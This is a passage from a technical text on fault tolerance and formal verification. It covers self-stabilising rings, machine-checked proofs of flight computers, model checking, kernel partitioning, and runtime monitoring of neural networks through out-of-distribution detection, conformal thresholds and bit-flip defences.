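- If *bad* is i, set reading i to any value.

These two lines are a formal fault hypothesis, a statement of which faults the design has to tolerate. The first allows only one sensor to fail, because its condition is false once a sensor has failed. The second lets that sensor stick, drift or jump without anyone listing the possibilities. In *Detectors and Correctors*, Arora and Kulkarni (1998) argue that such actions can represent any type of fault, including Byzantine faults and faults that the program cannot observe.

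Arora and Gouda's *Closure and convergence* (1993) defines fault tolerance exactly, using this idea. The definition has a set S of legal states, in which the machine does its job, and a larger set T, which includes every state the faults can lead to.

- Closure: the program's own actions never lead out of S, and neither the program nor the faults lead out of T.
- Convergence: once faults stop, the program returns from any state in T to a state in S.

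To prove closure, an engineer takes an arbitrary state in the set and shows that each action leads to a state in the set. This short list of checks covers runs of any length. Convergence requires faults to stop, because a program may never finish recovering if faults keep interrupting it. In practice, a pause between faults is sufficient if it is long enough for the program to recover.

### A ring that repairs itself

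Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, studied the extreme case in which T contains every possible state. He called a system self-stabilising if it always reaches a legal state from any starting state after a finite number of moves. As far as he knew, it had been an open question for more than a year whether nontrivial self-stabilising systems could exist.

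One of his solutions is a ring of computers that pass round a token, which might be permission to transmit on a shared bus. Each computer stores a number and can read only its own number and that of its left neighbour. With four computers, labelled 0 to 3, and numbers from 0 to 3, the rules are:

- Computer 0 has the token if its number equals computer 3's. It passes the token on by adding 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.
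- Any other computer has the token if its number differs from its left neighbour's. It passes the token on by copying that number.

A state is legal if exactly one computer has a token. Suppose that all four computers store a 1, so computer 0 has the token. A cosmic ray then flips a bit in computer 1, changing its 1 to a 3.

| Event | Numbers in computers 0 to 3 | Computers with a token |
|---|---|---|
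| Before the fault | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Bit flips in computer 1 | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Computer 2 moves | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 0, 1 and 3 |
| Computer 0 moves | 2, 3, 3, 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Computer 3 moves | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |

The ring recovers in whatever order the computers move. There is always at least one token. If computers 1 to 3 all match their left neighbours, all four numbers are equal and computer 0 has the token. Computers 1 to 3 can only copy, and they eventually have nothing left to copy unless computer 0 moves, so computer 0 keeps counting upwards. The other three hold at most three of the four possible numbers, so computer 0 eventually reaches a number that none of them holds. It cannot move again until that number has travelled all the way round, at which point all four numbers are equal and there is one token.

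Dijkstra left the proofs out of his two-page article, but he mentioned hearing that two computers with shared resources were using the solution within weeks of its discovery.

Before the ring recovers, up to three computers have permission to transmit at once, and their messages may collide. The ring also fails if a computer stops permanently, because the token never gets past it. The convergence proof is still correct, since its fault hypothesis covers only corrupted numbers.

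### Detectors and correctors

Arora and Kulkarni classify fault-tolerant programs by which properties they preserve when faults occur. A safety property rules out something bad, such as using a wrong value, while a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. A fail-safe program keeps its safety properties during faults but may stop making progress. A nonmasking program, such as Dijkstra's ring, may violate its specification for a while but recovers. A masking program meets its full specification even during faults.

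One example is a program that reads a value from memory after a fault has removed it. Without protection, the program returns an arbitrary value. Engineers can add a detector, which checks that the value is present before the program reads it. The program then never returns a wrong value, but it may wait forever. If they instead add a corrector, which fetches the missing value from a disk, the program may return a wrong value at first and the right one later. With both, the program waits for the fetch and returns only the right value.

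Formally, a detector watches a condition X and sets a flag Z. Z may be true only when X is true. If X stays true, Z must eventually become true and then remain true for as long as X does. A corrector must meet the same requirements and also make X true and keep it true.

Arora and Kulkarni prove that, under certain assumptions about how engineers derive the protected program from the unprotected one, every fail-safe program contains detectors, every nonmasking program contains correctors, and every masking program contains both. The result covers familiar techniques such as voting, checkpoints and exception handlers. However, "contains" means only that the program as a whole behaves as a detector or corrector should, so an engineer may not be able to point to a separate part that does the job. The definitions also require a detector's flag never to be wrong. A threshold on a noisy sensor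 cannot guarantee this, so the designer still has to calculate its rates of false alarms and missed faults.

### SIFT and the first machine-checked proofs

The designers of SIFT, an aircraft computer that voted in software, wanted a probability of failure below 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Goldberg, Green and colleagues (1984) explain in *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* that a reliability model simple enough to use might not accurately represent the machine. The designers therefore extended the project to include a proof that the design matched the model.

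SIFT's designers kept the design simple to make a proof possible, and described it at several levels. The top level specified the inputs and outputs of each task. Lower levels added the replication of tasks on several processors, the timing of those processors and finally the program. Goldberg and colleagues considered these verification techniques at least as important as the computer. But SIFT was designed to tolerate only malfunctions of the computer hardware, not incorrect flight-control programs or faulty sensors, actuators and communication channels.

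SIFT's processors also needed a way to keep their clocks synchronized when some were faulty. Lamport and Melliar-Smith published the algorithm for this, with a proof, in 1985. Three years later, Rushby and Friedrich von Henke checked the proof with EHDM, a program that accepts a proof step only if it follows from fixed rules of logic. They found mistakes in the proof of the main theorem and in all but one of its supporting lemmas.

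One mistake was in the use of an approximation. The original argument showed that if two clocks differ by less than δ in one period, they differ by less than *approximately* δ in the next, but repeating that step can let the error grow. If each period added only 0.1 per cent of δ, the limit would double after 1,000 periods. Rushby and von Henke removed the approximations and proved that the algorithm works, with a simpler argument than the original. The work took about three months, but a workstation could then recheck all 182 proofs in ten minutes, which made later changes quick. When a NASA engineer found that his hardware kept the clocks closer together than predicted, it took a couple of days to adjust the proof and extend it to a wider range of faults.

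### A flaw in a published agreement algorithm

Tolerating two Byzantine faults takes seven units (see "Voting among redundant copies"), but many broken units simply go silent. In 1988 Philip Thambidurai and You-Keun Park proposed an agreement algorithm that treats obvious faults, such as silence, differently from Byzantine ones. It was meant to tolerate one silent unit and one Byzantine unit with five units in total.

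Rushby tried to verify the algorithm and found a bug in how a unit reports that it has received nothing. Suppose the source, S, is silent and D is Byzantine, while A, B and C are healthy. A, B and C each report to the others that nothing arrived. If the receivers discard all these error reports before they vote, only D's value is left. D can send a 1 to A and a 0 to B, so that two healthy units use different values.

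Rushby and Patrick Lincoln corrected the algorithm and verified the new version in 1992 with PVS, the successor to EHDM. Their algorithm treats "I received an error" as a value, so three matching reports outvote D. According to Rushby's SRI talk, this proof was much harder than the one for purely Byzantine faults because it involved more cases and more arithmetic.

Programmers can introduce errors when they turn a verified algorithm into code. *Functional Reasoning for Distributed Systems with Failures* (Ni, 2025) addresses this problem with two linked programming languages, Sync and Async. A compiler translates Sync programs into Async programs, from which engineers can extract executable code. A proof in the Rocq proof checker shows that any safety property of the Sync program also holds for the compiled version. Ni used the languages to verify the safety of two fault-tolerant agreement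 protocols. A safety proof rules out wrong decisions but does not show that the computers will ever reach a decision.

### Errors in redundancy management

Writing a precise specification can expose mistakes before anyone attempts a proof. Draper's engineers designed a circuit called the Scoreboard for the hardware that connected the processors of a fault-tolerant parallel computer. The circuit worked the first time and passed every test, but Lala and Harper report that a partial formal specification uncovered several omissions in its high-level specification. One of them would have made all channels halt at the same time. It was triggered by unusual inputs that ordinary tests would leave out but that could realistically occur in service.

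Model checking automates the search for such cases. A model checker examines every state that a finite model can reach and, if a requirement fails, produces a sequence of steps leading to the failure. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (Storm, 2009) describes a trial on software that managed triplicated sensors in an unmanned aircraft. Rockwell Collins translated the design into a form suitable for model checking and checked 62 properties. The sensor voter alone had 6 × 10¹³ reachable states. Examining them at a million per second would take almost two years, so the model checker represented large sets of states as logical formulas and processed each set at once.

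Rockwell Collins found 12 errors this way. Lockheed Martin spent 50% more effort testing the same software and found none, but its tests were not comprehensive, which makes the comparison less one-sided. Three of the 12 errors concerned requirements that the demonstration system did not implement, one was a duplicate, and two led to changes in the requirements. None of the remaining six affected flight safety, and Storm estimates that thorough testing would probably have found three of them. The other three involved events that are hard to stage in a test, such as intermittent or nearly simultaneous failures.

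AlliedSignal's redundancy-management software for the X-33, a prototype for a reusable NASA launch vehicle, was harder to check. In *Verification of the Redundancy Management System for Space Launch Vehicle*, Sokolsky, Younis and colleagues modelled its pseudocode, an informal outline that programmers write before the real program. A misplaced parenthesis made a large section run only once in a much longer cycle instead of every 10 milliseconds. The delivered software contained none of the errors they found. In some cases, programmers had updated the code when the requirements changed but had not updated the pseudocode.

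Sokolsky and colleagues could analyse only 11 of the 32 requirements. Seven others had no meaning in their simplified model, and most of those that involved several computers needed too much memory to check. They showed that the healthy computers would exclude a faulty one in time, but only for the particular faults they inserted. Checking a model with about 27,000 states took 22 minutes and 702 megabytes of memory. Most of the errors they encountered came from their own hand translation of the pseudocode.

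### Proving that partitions are separate

Programs that share a processor run in partitions, which should keep a fault in a maintenance log from disturbing the flight controls (see "Isolating components so that faults do not spread"). Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this idea a mathematical form in 1982, which they called non-interference. Let w be any sequence of actions by partitions A and B, and let w′ be the same sequence without A's actions. A does not interfere with B if

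what B observes after w = what B observes after w′

for every possible w. Since A's actions can be anything, the definition includes a program in A that has gone completely wrong. If A may legitimately send messages to B, engineers use a modified definition that allows an effect only through the approved channel.

Engineers prove facts about single steps because they cannot check every sequence individually. They mainly prove that a step by A changes nothing B can observe, and that the result of a step by B depends only on what B can observe. Induction on the length of the sequence then extends the result to all sequences.

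The best-known proof about an operating system covers seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and processor time. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the C code behaves as its specification requires, which rules out crashes and unsafe memory access by the kernel itself. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on certain processors and showed that seL4, when suitably configured, prevents partitions from changing or obtaining one another's data without permission.

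These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, so they do not cover a bit flip in the table that assigns memory to partitions. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code and some short assembly routines were correct. Designers still have to deal separately with devices that write directly to memory and with competition for the cache, two known gaps in partitioning.

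### Turning a requirement into a monitor

When a system is too large or too poorly understood to prove correct, engineers can check a requirement while the system runs. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, define runtime verification as extracting information from a running system and checking whether it satisfies or violates stated properties. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, lets engineers write such properties precisely and compile them into monitors automatically.

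Suppose that an aircraft is taxiing along a runway and e is its heading error in degrees. If the error exceeds 10 degrees, it must fall to 8 or less within 3 seconds:

□(|e| > 10 → ◇[0,3] |e| ≤ 8).

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds". With one sample per second, the monitor might produce this:

| Second | Heading error | Monitor |
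|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No deadline |
| 1 | 12 | Sets a deadline at second 4 |
| 2 | 11 | Waits |
| 3 | 9 | Waits |
| 4 | 7 | Requirement met, deadline cancelled |
| 5 | 11 | Sets a deadline at second 8 |
| 6 | 13 | Waits |
| 7 | 12 | Waits |
| 8 | 11 | Alarm |

The compiled monitor needs to store only the earliest deadline, because an error of 8 degrees or less also satisfies all the later deadlines. It cannot raise the alarm before second 8, because until then the aircraft could still straighten up in time.

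R2U2, a monitoring system that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center helped develop, evaluates formulas of this kind alongside the system it observes, typically once or ten times a second. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, applies R2U2 to a simulated aircraft whose neural network estimates its position on the runway from camera images. Among related NASA tools, FRET translates requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic, and Copilot generates monitors in C that use a fixed amount of memory. Slagel and colleagues use PVS to prove that switching to a backup controller keeps a drone safe. In one example, they learned from the proof that they also had to limit the time between the monitor's samples.

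Writing the formula is a possible source of mistakes. He and colleagues wanted an alarm if a large heading error persisted for more than 10 seconds, and they print the requirement as

□((|e| > 10) U[0,9] (|e| ≤ 8)).

Under its usual definition, the operator U, for "until", requires the left-hand condition to hold continuously until the right-hand one becomes true. An error of 9 degrees satisfies neither condition, so a monitor compiled from this formula would raise an alarm at second 3 in the table, while the aircraft was straightening up. A compiler would accept the formula because it is a valid requirement, but it is not the one that He and colleagues describe.

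### When the assumptions are wrong

A proof cannot establish that the fault hypothesis matches the faults a machine will meet. Ariane 5's designers planned only for random hardware faults. Under that hypothesis, an engineer could have proved that the spare inertial unit would take over, but the proof would not have covered the software exception that stopped both units. Rushby argues that checking assumptions against the real world is necessarily informal and imperfect. He recommends proofs about simple, general models, because people can judge a few broad assumptions more easily than many detailed ones.

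The requirement can be wrong too. Storm notes that formal methods leave open whether the proven properties adequately characterise the system. The experimental X-29A aircraft had one air data probe on its nose and two on its sides. Its software used the nose probe's value if it was within a threshold of both side probes' values. The threshold was wide because the side probes were inaccurate in some flight conditions. At low speed, a nose probe that failed and read zero would still have been within the threshold, and the aircraft would have gone out of control. Engineers discovered the problem in a simulation, after 162 flights. A proof that the software followed its rule would not have revealed it, because the rule itself was wrong.

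## Detecting when a learned component is wrong

Once a simulation had exposed the X-29A's faulty rule, engineers could read the rule and correct it. A neural network has no such rule to read, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network gives the right answer for most of the training examples.

### Where the classical methods fail

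A fault detector needs something to compare a value with. A flight computer can check a yaw-rate sensor against the formula for a steady turn, but nobody can write a formula for the correct output of a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks that a monitor could use.

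The missing specification also undermines testing. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Testers derive tests from the requirements, then look for code that the tests never ran, because it might do something unintended. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that nothing in a network's code can be traced to a requirement. A network runs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a test that executes all of them reveals little about which objects the network will miss.

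A network can also be wrong when no part has broken. A gap in its training data is a kind of design fault that stays dormant until the camera captures something the data didn't cover. Even then, the processor passes its built-in tests and resets the watchdog on time. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image, so a retry repeats the mistake, a self-checking pair finds no mismatch, and a vote among three identical copies selects the same wrong answer.

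A learned component's wrong output may look valid. A network that misses a pedestrian still sends the car's planning software a well-formed list of the other objects in the scene. The correct answer is often unavailable during operation, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025). Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error.

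### Signs that something may be wrong

The cheapest sign is the network's own confidence. A network that sorts objects into classes calculates a raw score z for each class and usually converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

A network can use the softmax function to convert its scores for each class into shares that add up to 1. Scores of 6 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car give pedestrian a share of 99 per cent. A monitor might reject any answer below 70 per cent, but if the object is a deer and the network has no class for deer, one of the three shares can still be 99 per cent. Engineers can reduce general overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant before the conversion. Dividing by 3 lowers the 99 per cent to 76 per cent. But they choose the constant using familiar images, so it may not suit the deer. An object that the network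 overlooks entirely may have no confidence score.

A second type of monitor measures how far an input is from the training data. It can use properties of the image, such as brightness, or features, which are the values that the network calculates in its inner layers. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of features for the new image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. For a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. A simpler monitor stores the highest and lowest value of each feature seen in training and rejects any image with a feature outside its range. Both monitors detect whether an image is unusual, not whether the answer is wrong.

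An ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. If five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the spread shows that the answer is doubtful. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout, a less demanding substitute, uses one network but still has to run it several times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. Both methods miss the error when all the answers are wrong in the same way, as those of separately trained models often are (see "Faults that hit every copy at once").

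Consistency checks rely on the world changing gradually. If a network detects a pedestrian in five successive frames but not in the next, though nothing blocks the view, at least one of those outputs is probably wrong. The corresponding check for robots compares the movements a network plans now with those it planned a moment ago for the same period. Neither check can detect a consistent mistake, such as missing a pedestrian in every frame.

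Comparison with another sensor can reveal a learned component's error, provided that the sensor works on a different principle. Cofer's team tested this on an aircraft whose network estimated its distance from the taxiway centreline using camera images. Separate monitors estimated the same distance using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial measurements. The team deliberately trained the network badly, on morning images only, and then ran it in the afternoon, when the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This works well for a single number such as a distance, but in a busy street the sensors may disagree because a parked van blocks only one sensor's view.

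Physical plausibility checks are the closest equivalent to the range and rate checks used for ordinary sensors. If a pedestrian appears to move 4 metres between frames at ten frames a second, the implied speed is 40 metres per second, far faster than anyone can run, so the network has probably confused two people or misjudged a distance. Engineers can write and verify these checks like any other software. However, the checks cannot catch a wrong answer that is physically possible, such as when the network reports that an occupied road is empty.

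### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on monitoring neural networks tests whether a monitor recognises inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong test, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. A monitor that judges images only by familiarity will reject some correct outputs, which makes the machine less useful without making it safer, and will accept some mistakes.

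"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of some test images, a network's accuracy fell from about 94 to 80 per cent. It is unclear whether the brighter images should count as unfamiliar, because the network made more mistakes on them but still classified most of them correctly. By contrast, anyone with labelled data can check whether an answer is wrong.

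To measure the difference, the researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they could do because they had assembled the test sets and knew where each image came from. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. Some sets contained objects from new classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. In most cases, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did best on new classes, where the network is wrong about every unfamiliar image by definition, but even there it typically missed that many.

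The share of missed errors depends on how common unfamiliar images are, and it could be much higher on the road. Suppose 1 per cent of images are unfamiliar, and the network misclassifies half of those and 1 per cent of the rest. In 10,000 images, it makes 50 mistakes on unfamiliar images and 99 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only about a third of these mistakes, and would also reject 50 images that the network had classified correctly.

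Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. A monitor based on boxes of feature values was clearly the most cautious about errors, but its results on unfamiliar images did not show this. They improved a simple version of this monitor by leaving out training images that the network got wrong, which had stretched the boxes. It then caught 77 per cent of errors, up from 75, and the proportion of its alarms that were correct barely changed.

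A learned controller can also keep working in conditions unlike its training data. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's mass in the simulation. The cart's motion no longer resembled the training data, but on average the network still kept the pole upright.

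### False alarms when errors are rare

A monitor that catches 95 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good frames sounds useful. Suppose that it watches a network that processes ten frames a second and dangerously misreads 1 frame in 10,000. An hour contains 36,000 frames, of which 3.6 are misread on average. The monitor produces

3.6 × 0.95 ≈ 3.4 true alarms and

35,996 × 0.05 ≈ 1,800 false ones.

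Only about 1 alarm in 530 is real. A car that braked at every alarm would brake every two seconds. The monitor would also miss a dangerous frame about every five and a half hours, which is far too often to bring the network near the failure rates that aviation requires.

To keep false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could flag at most 1 in 36,000 good frames. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more errors (see "Detecting a fault with thresholds"). Requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut false alarms to about 4.5 an hour if the frames were independent, but successive frames are nearly identical.

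An early experiment shows how much the reliability of a monitor's alarms depends on the network's error rate. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) records which of a network's units are active for each class during training, and raises an alarm when a new image produces a very different pattern. On a set of German traffic signs, it flagged 4.58 per cent of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54 per cent of those. The false alarms amounted to about 2.1 per cent of all images, or 750 an hour at ten frames a second. If the network misread only 1 frame in 10,000, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 would point to a real error, even if the monitor worked just as well.

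### Tests on runways and roads

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, number of edges, and entropy (how varied the image is). The third checked whether the network's internal values fell within the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless the network's outline of the runway closely overlapped the true one.

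The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. The first two columns of figures in the table are percentages of all images, and the last column is derived from the published results.

| Monitors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Flight position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
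| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors stopped about half of the wrong answers, but largely by rejecting 41 per cent of all images. The answers left for the aircraft to use were only slightly more accurate than the full set. This is not an entirely fair test of the first monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the intended approach whether or not the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

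The monitors performed differently on images that the researchers had damaged. With a medium amount of random noise, the network was wrong on 60 per cent of images. The image-property monitor rejected every image, including the 40 per cent that the network got right, while the monitor of internal values caught only about one error in 16. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the image-property monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors, apparently because the blur left the four properties close to their usual values.

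*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor designed to detect when a network overlooks road users such as pedestrians. The network detects objects using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor summarises the network's internal values in each frame and looks for patterns across the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. A frame counted as an error if the network missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames (about 15 per cent).

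One measure of such a monitor is the probability that it gives a random error frame a higher alarm score than a random good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The new monitor reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that saw only one frame. To catch 95 per cent of the error frames, it had to flag 75.9 per cent of the good ones. Only 18 per cent of its alarms would then be real, barely more than the 15 per cent if it flagged every frame.

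A monitor based on the network's highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss, but also more objects that the network detects with high confidence. A fairer test might examine the confidence for each object separately, although this would not help with objects that the network never reports. The researchers describe their own monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation, not as a safety guarantee by itself. Once the summaries are ready, it takes only 0.159 milliseconds to evaluate on an ordinary processor.

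### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

All of these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The designer collects n examples of correct operation that played no part in training, calculates their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below α, the designer sets the threshold at

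q = the k-th lowest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The brackets mean "round up". With 99 examples and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof, which is short. If the new example comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. Therefore

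P(new score ≤ q) ≥ k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If there are no ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the threshold is not much higher than necessary. With fewer than 19 examples, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. Limiting false alarms to 1 frame in 36,000 requires at least 35,999 examples. An hour of driving yields that many frames, but they all come from the same few roads and the same weather.

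For robots, researchers often apply the limit on false alarms to a whole task instead of a single frame. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold using the highest score from each run of a two-armed robot. With α = 0.05, about five of every 100 correctly completed tasks would trigger a false alarm, however many frames each task contains. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also varies the threshold during the task, since a score that is normal at one stage may be unusual at another.

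The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed errors. It holds however good or bad the network and monitor are, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains for predictions in general. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the 5 per cent limit but catch only 5 per cent of the errors. To limit missed errors instead, designers can calibrate on examples of failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this with robot movements that caused a spill, so that the probability of accepting such a movement is at most α. This method does not limit false alarms, and designers have to collect enough examples of failure.

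The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of a car's driving is at night, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could mean no false alarms during the day and a rate of 50 per cent at night. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the limit for each situation without assumptions about the data. Designers can calibrate day and night separately, but each division leaves fewer examples for setting each threshold.

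The most important condition is exchangeability, which means that calibration and operating examples are so alike that their order carries no information. Wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings all violate it. So does an unfamiliar task, when a monitor would be most useful. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the guarantee for its failure detector likewise holds only if operating conditions do not shift.

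Several extensions relax this condition. The robust method in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) raises the threshold to allow for a shift of limited size, but the designer must know the limit in advance. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) lowers the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − α − η, where η allows for non-exchangeable data.

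Lin and colleagues use an adaptive method that corrects itself during operation. Their monitor predicts how close a car will come to an obstacle and adds a safety margin. After each step, it updates the error rate δₜ that it uses to calculate the margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 if it was sufficient. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes balance when one margin in ten is too small. The average error rate approaches the target however conditions change, but only in the long run. With these settings, it takes about 18,000 steps to guarantee that the average is within one percentage point of the target.

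The method also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. This is easy to get for the position of a car a few steps ahead, and Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact positions of all obstacles. But a network that misses a pedestrian may never receive the correction. In their simulation of a small car in a corridor, the ordinary conformal method predicted 66 per cent of safety violations in familiar conditions and 56 per cent when five of the car's 21 laser beams were missing. The robust method predicted 50 and 45 per cent. The adaptive method, combined with retraining on recent mistakes, did better in nearly all the tests.

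### A flipped bit in a network

A network runs on hardware that can break like any other. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction f, and its value is

±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 127).

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the first of those eight bits, E becomes 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes

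2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Most bit flips in a model's weights do little harm, but a few are disastrous. If 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the last bit of its fraction changes it by only 0.00000006. Flipping the first exponent bit usually makes a weight enormous, because weights are usually smaller than 1 and that bit is therefore nearly always 0. Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage, because no flip can change a value by more than about half of the available range.

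One defence is to limit the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. Engineers run the network on its training images and record the largest activation in each layer. If a layer's largest activation is 12, the program replaces anything above 12 in that layer with 12 during operation. A weight with a flipped bit may still affect the answer, but it no longer overwhelms every other value. The program can also detect faults by reporting each replacement. Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman tested such limits on eight networks in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2021). The limits made the networks 3 to 50 times more resilient to transient hardware faults, with negligible extra computing and no loss of accuracy.

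An activation limit of 12 does not detect a fault that changes a value from 0.2 to 8. An unusual but genuine image may also produce a value above the limit, which would cause a false alarm and alter the output of a network that has no fault. If the flipped bit is in a stored weight, the fault affects every image until the computer reloads the weights. Because the weights do not change during operation, the computer can find such faults by regularly comparing their checksum with a stored one.

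Checksums can also cover the calculation itself, using a method that Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published in 1984. Most of a network's computation is multiplying a table of weights W by a list of inputs. Suppose that W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and that both inputs are 1. The outputs are 3 and 7, which add up to 10. The computer can add up the columns of W in advance, which gives (4, 6), then multiply each sum by its input and add the results, which also gives 10. If a fault turns the 7 into a 9, the outputs add up to 12, which doesn't match the 10 from the column sums. With real weights, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly, so this check needs a threshold too.

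### Silent data corruption

Manufacturing defects or ageing cause some chips to give wrong results without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. Unlike an error from a particle strike, this kind of error may recur whenever the same chip performs the same operation on the same data. A retry on that chip can therefore repeat the mistake, but comparing its result with a second chip's would reveal it.

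The best evidence comes from data centres, which run enough chips for rare defects to appear regularly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions while Meta trained a language model on 16,384 processors for 54 days, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is one per 3.5 million processor-hours, counting only the cases that were noticed. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025) puts the frequency of such faults at about one in a thousand devices.

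*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines how these faults affect a network. The researchers compared defective machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service with healthy ones, step by step, on the same training runs. Most individual errors were small, but over time they could lead training to different final weights, and on some machines they caused sudden jumps in the network's error.

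No comparable figures exist for the computers in cars and aircraft, which use different chips and often have more protection. A car's neural network, however, is trained in a data centre. If a defective processor corrupts the training, every car in the fleet receives the same altered weights. A checksum made after training will not detect the error, because it is calculated from the altered weights, so only tests of the finished network can reveal the damage.

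### What regulators ask for

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) starts from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a learned component is supposed to work. Under the guidance, designers should give the system a way to check that its inputs stay within the limits for which they have established its performance, and that its outputs remain acceptable. The limits cover both the range of each input and how the inputs are distributed, so a range check alone is not enough. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on this guidance.

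Writing down the operating conditions is harder than it sounds. Dario and colleagues used runway images from a public dataset made for this task, but only 64 per cent of its 12,212 training images met the conditions they had specified, so they removed the rest before training. Their monitor could check the aircraft's position but not the weather, because the dataset did not record it.

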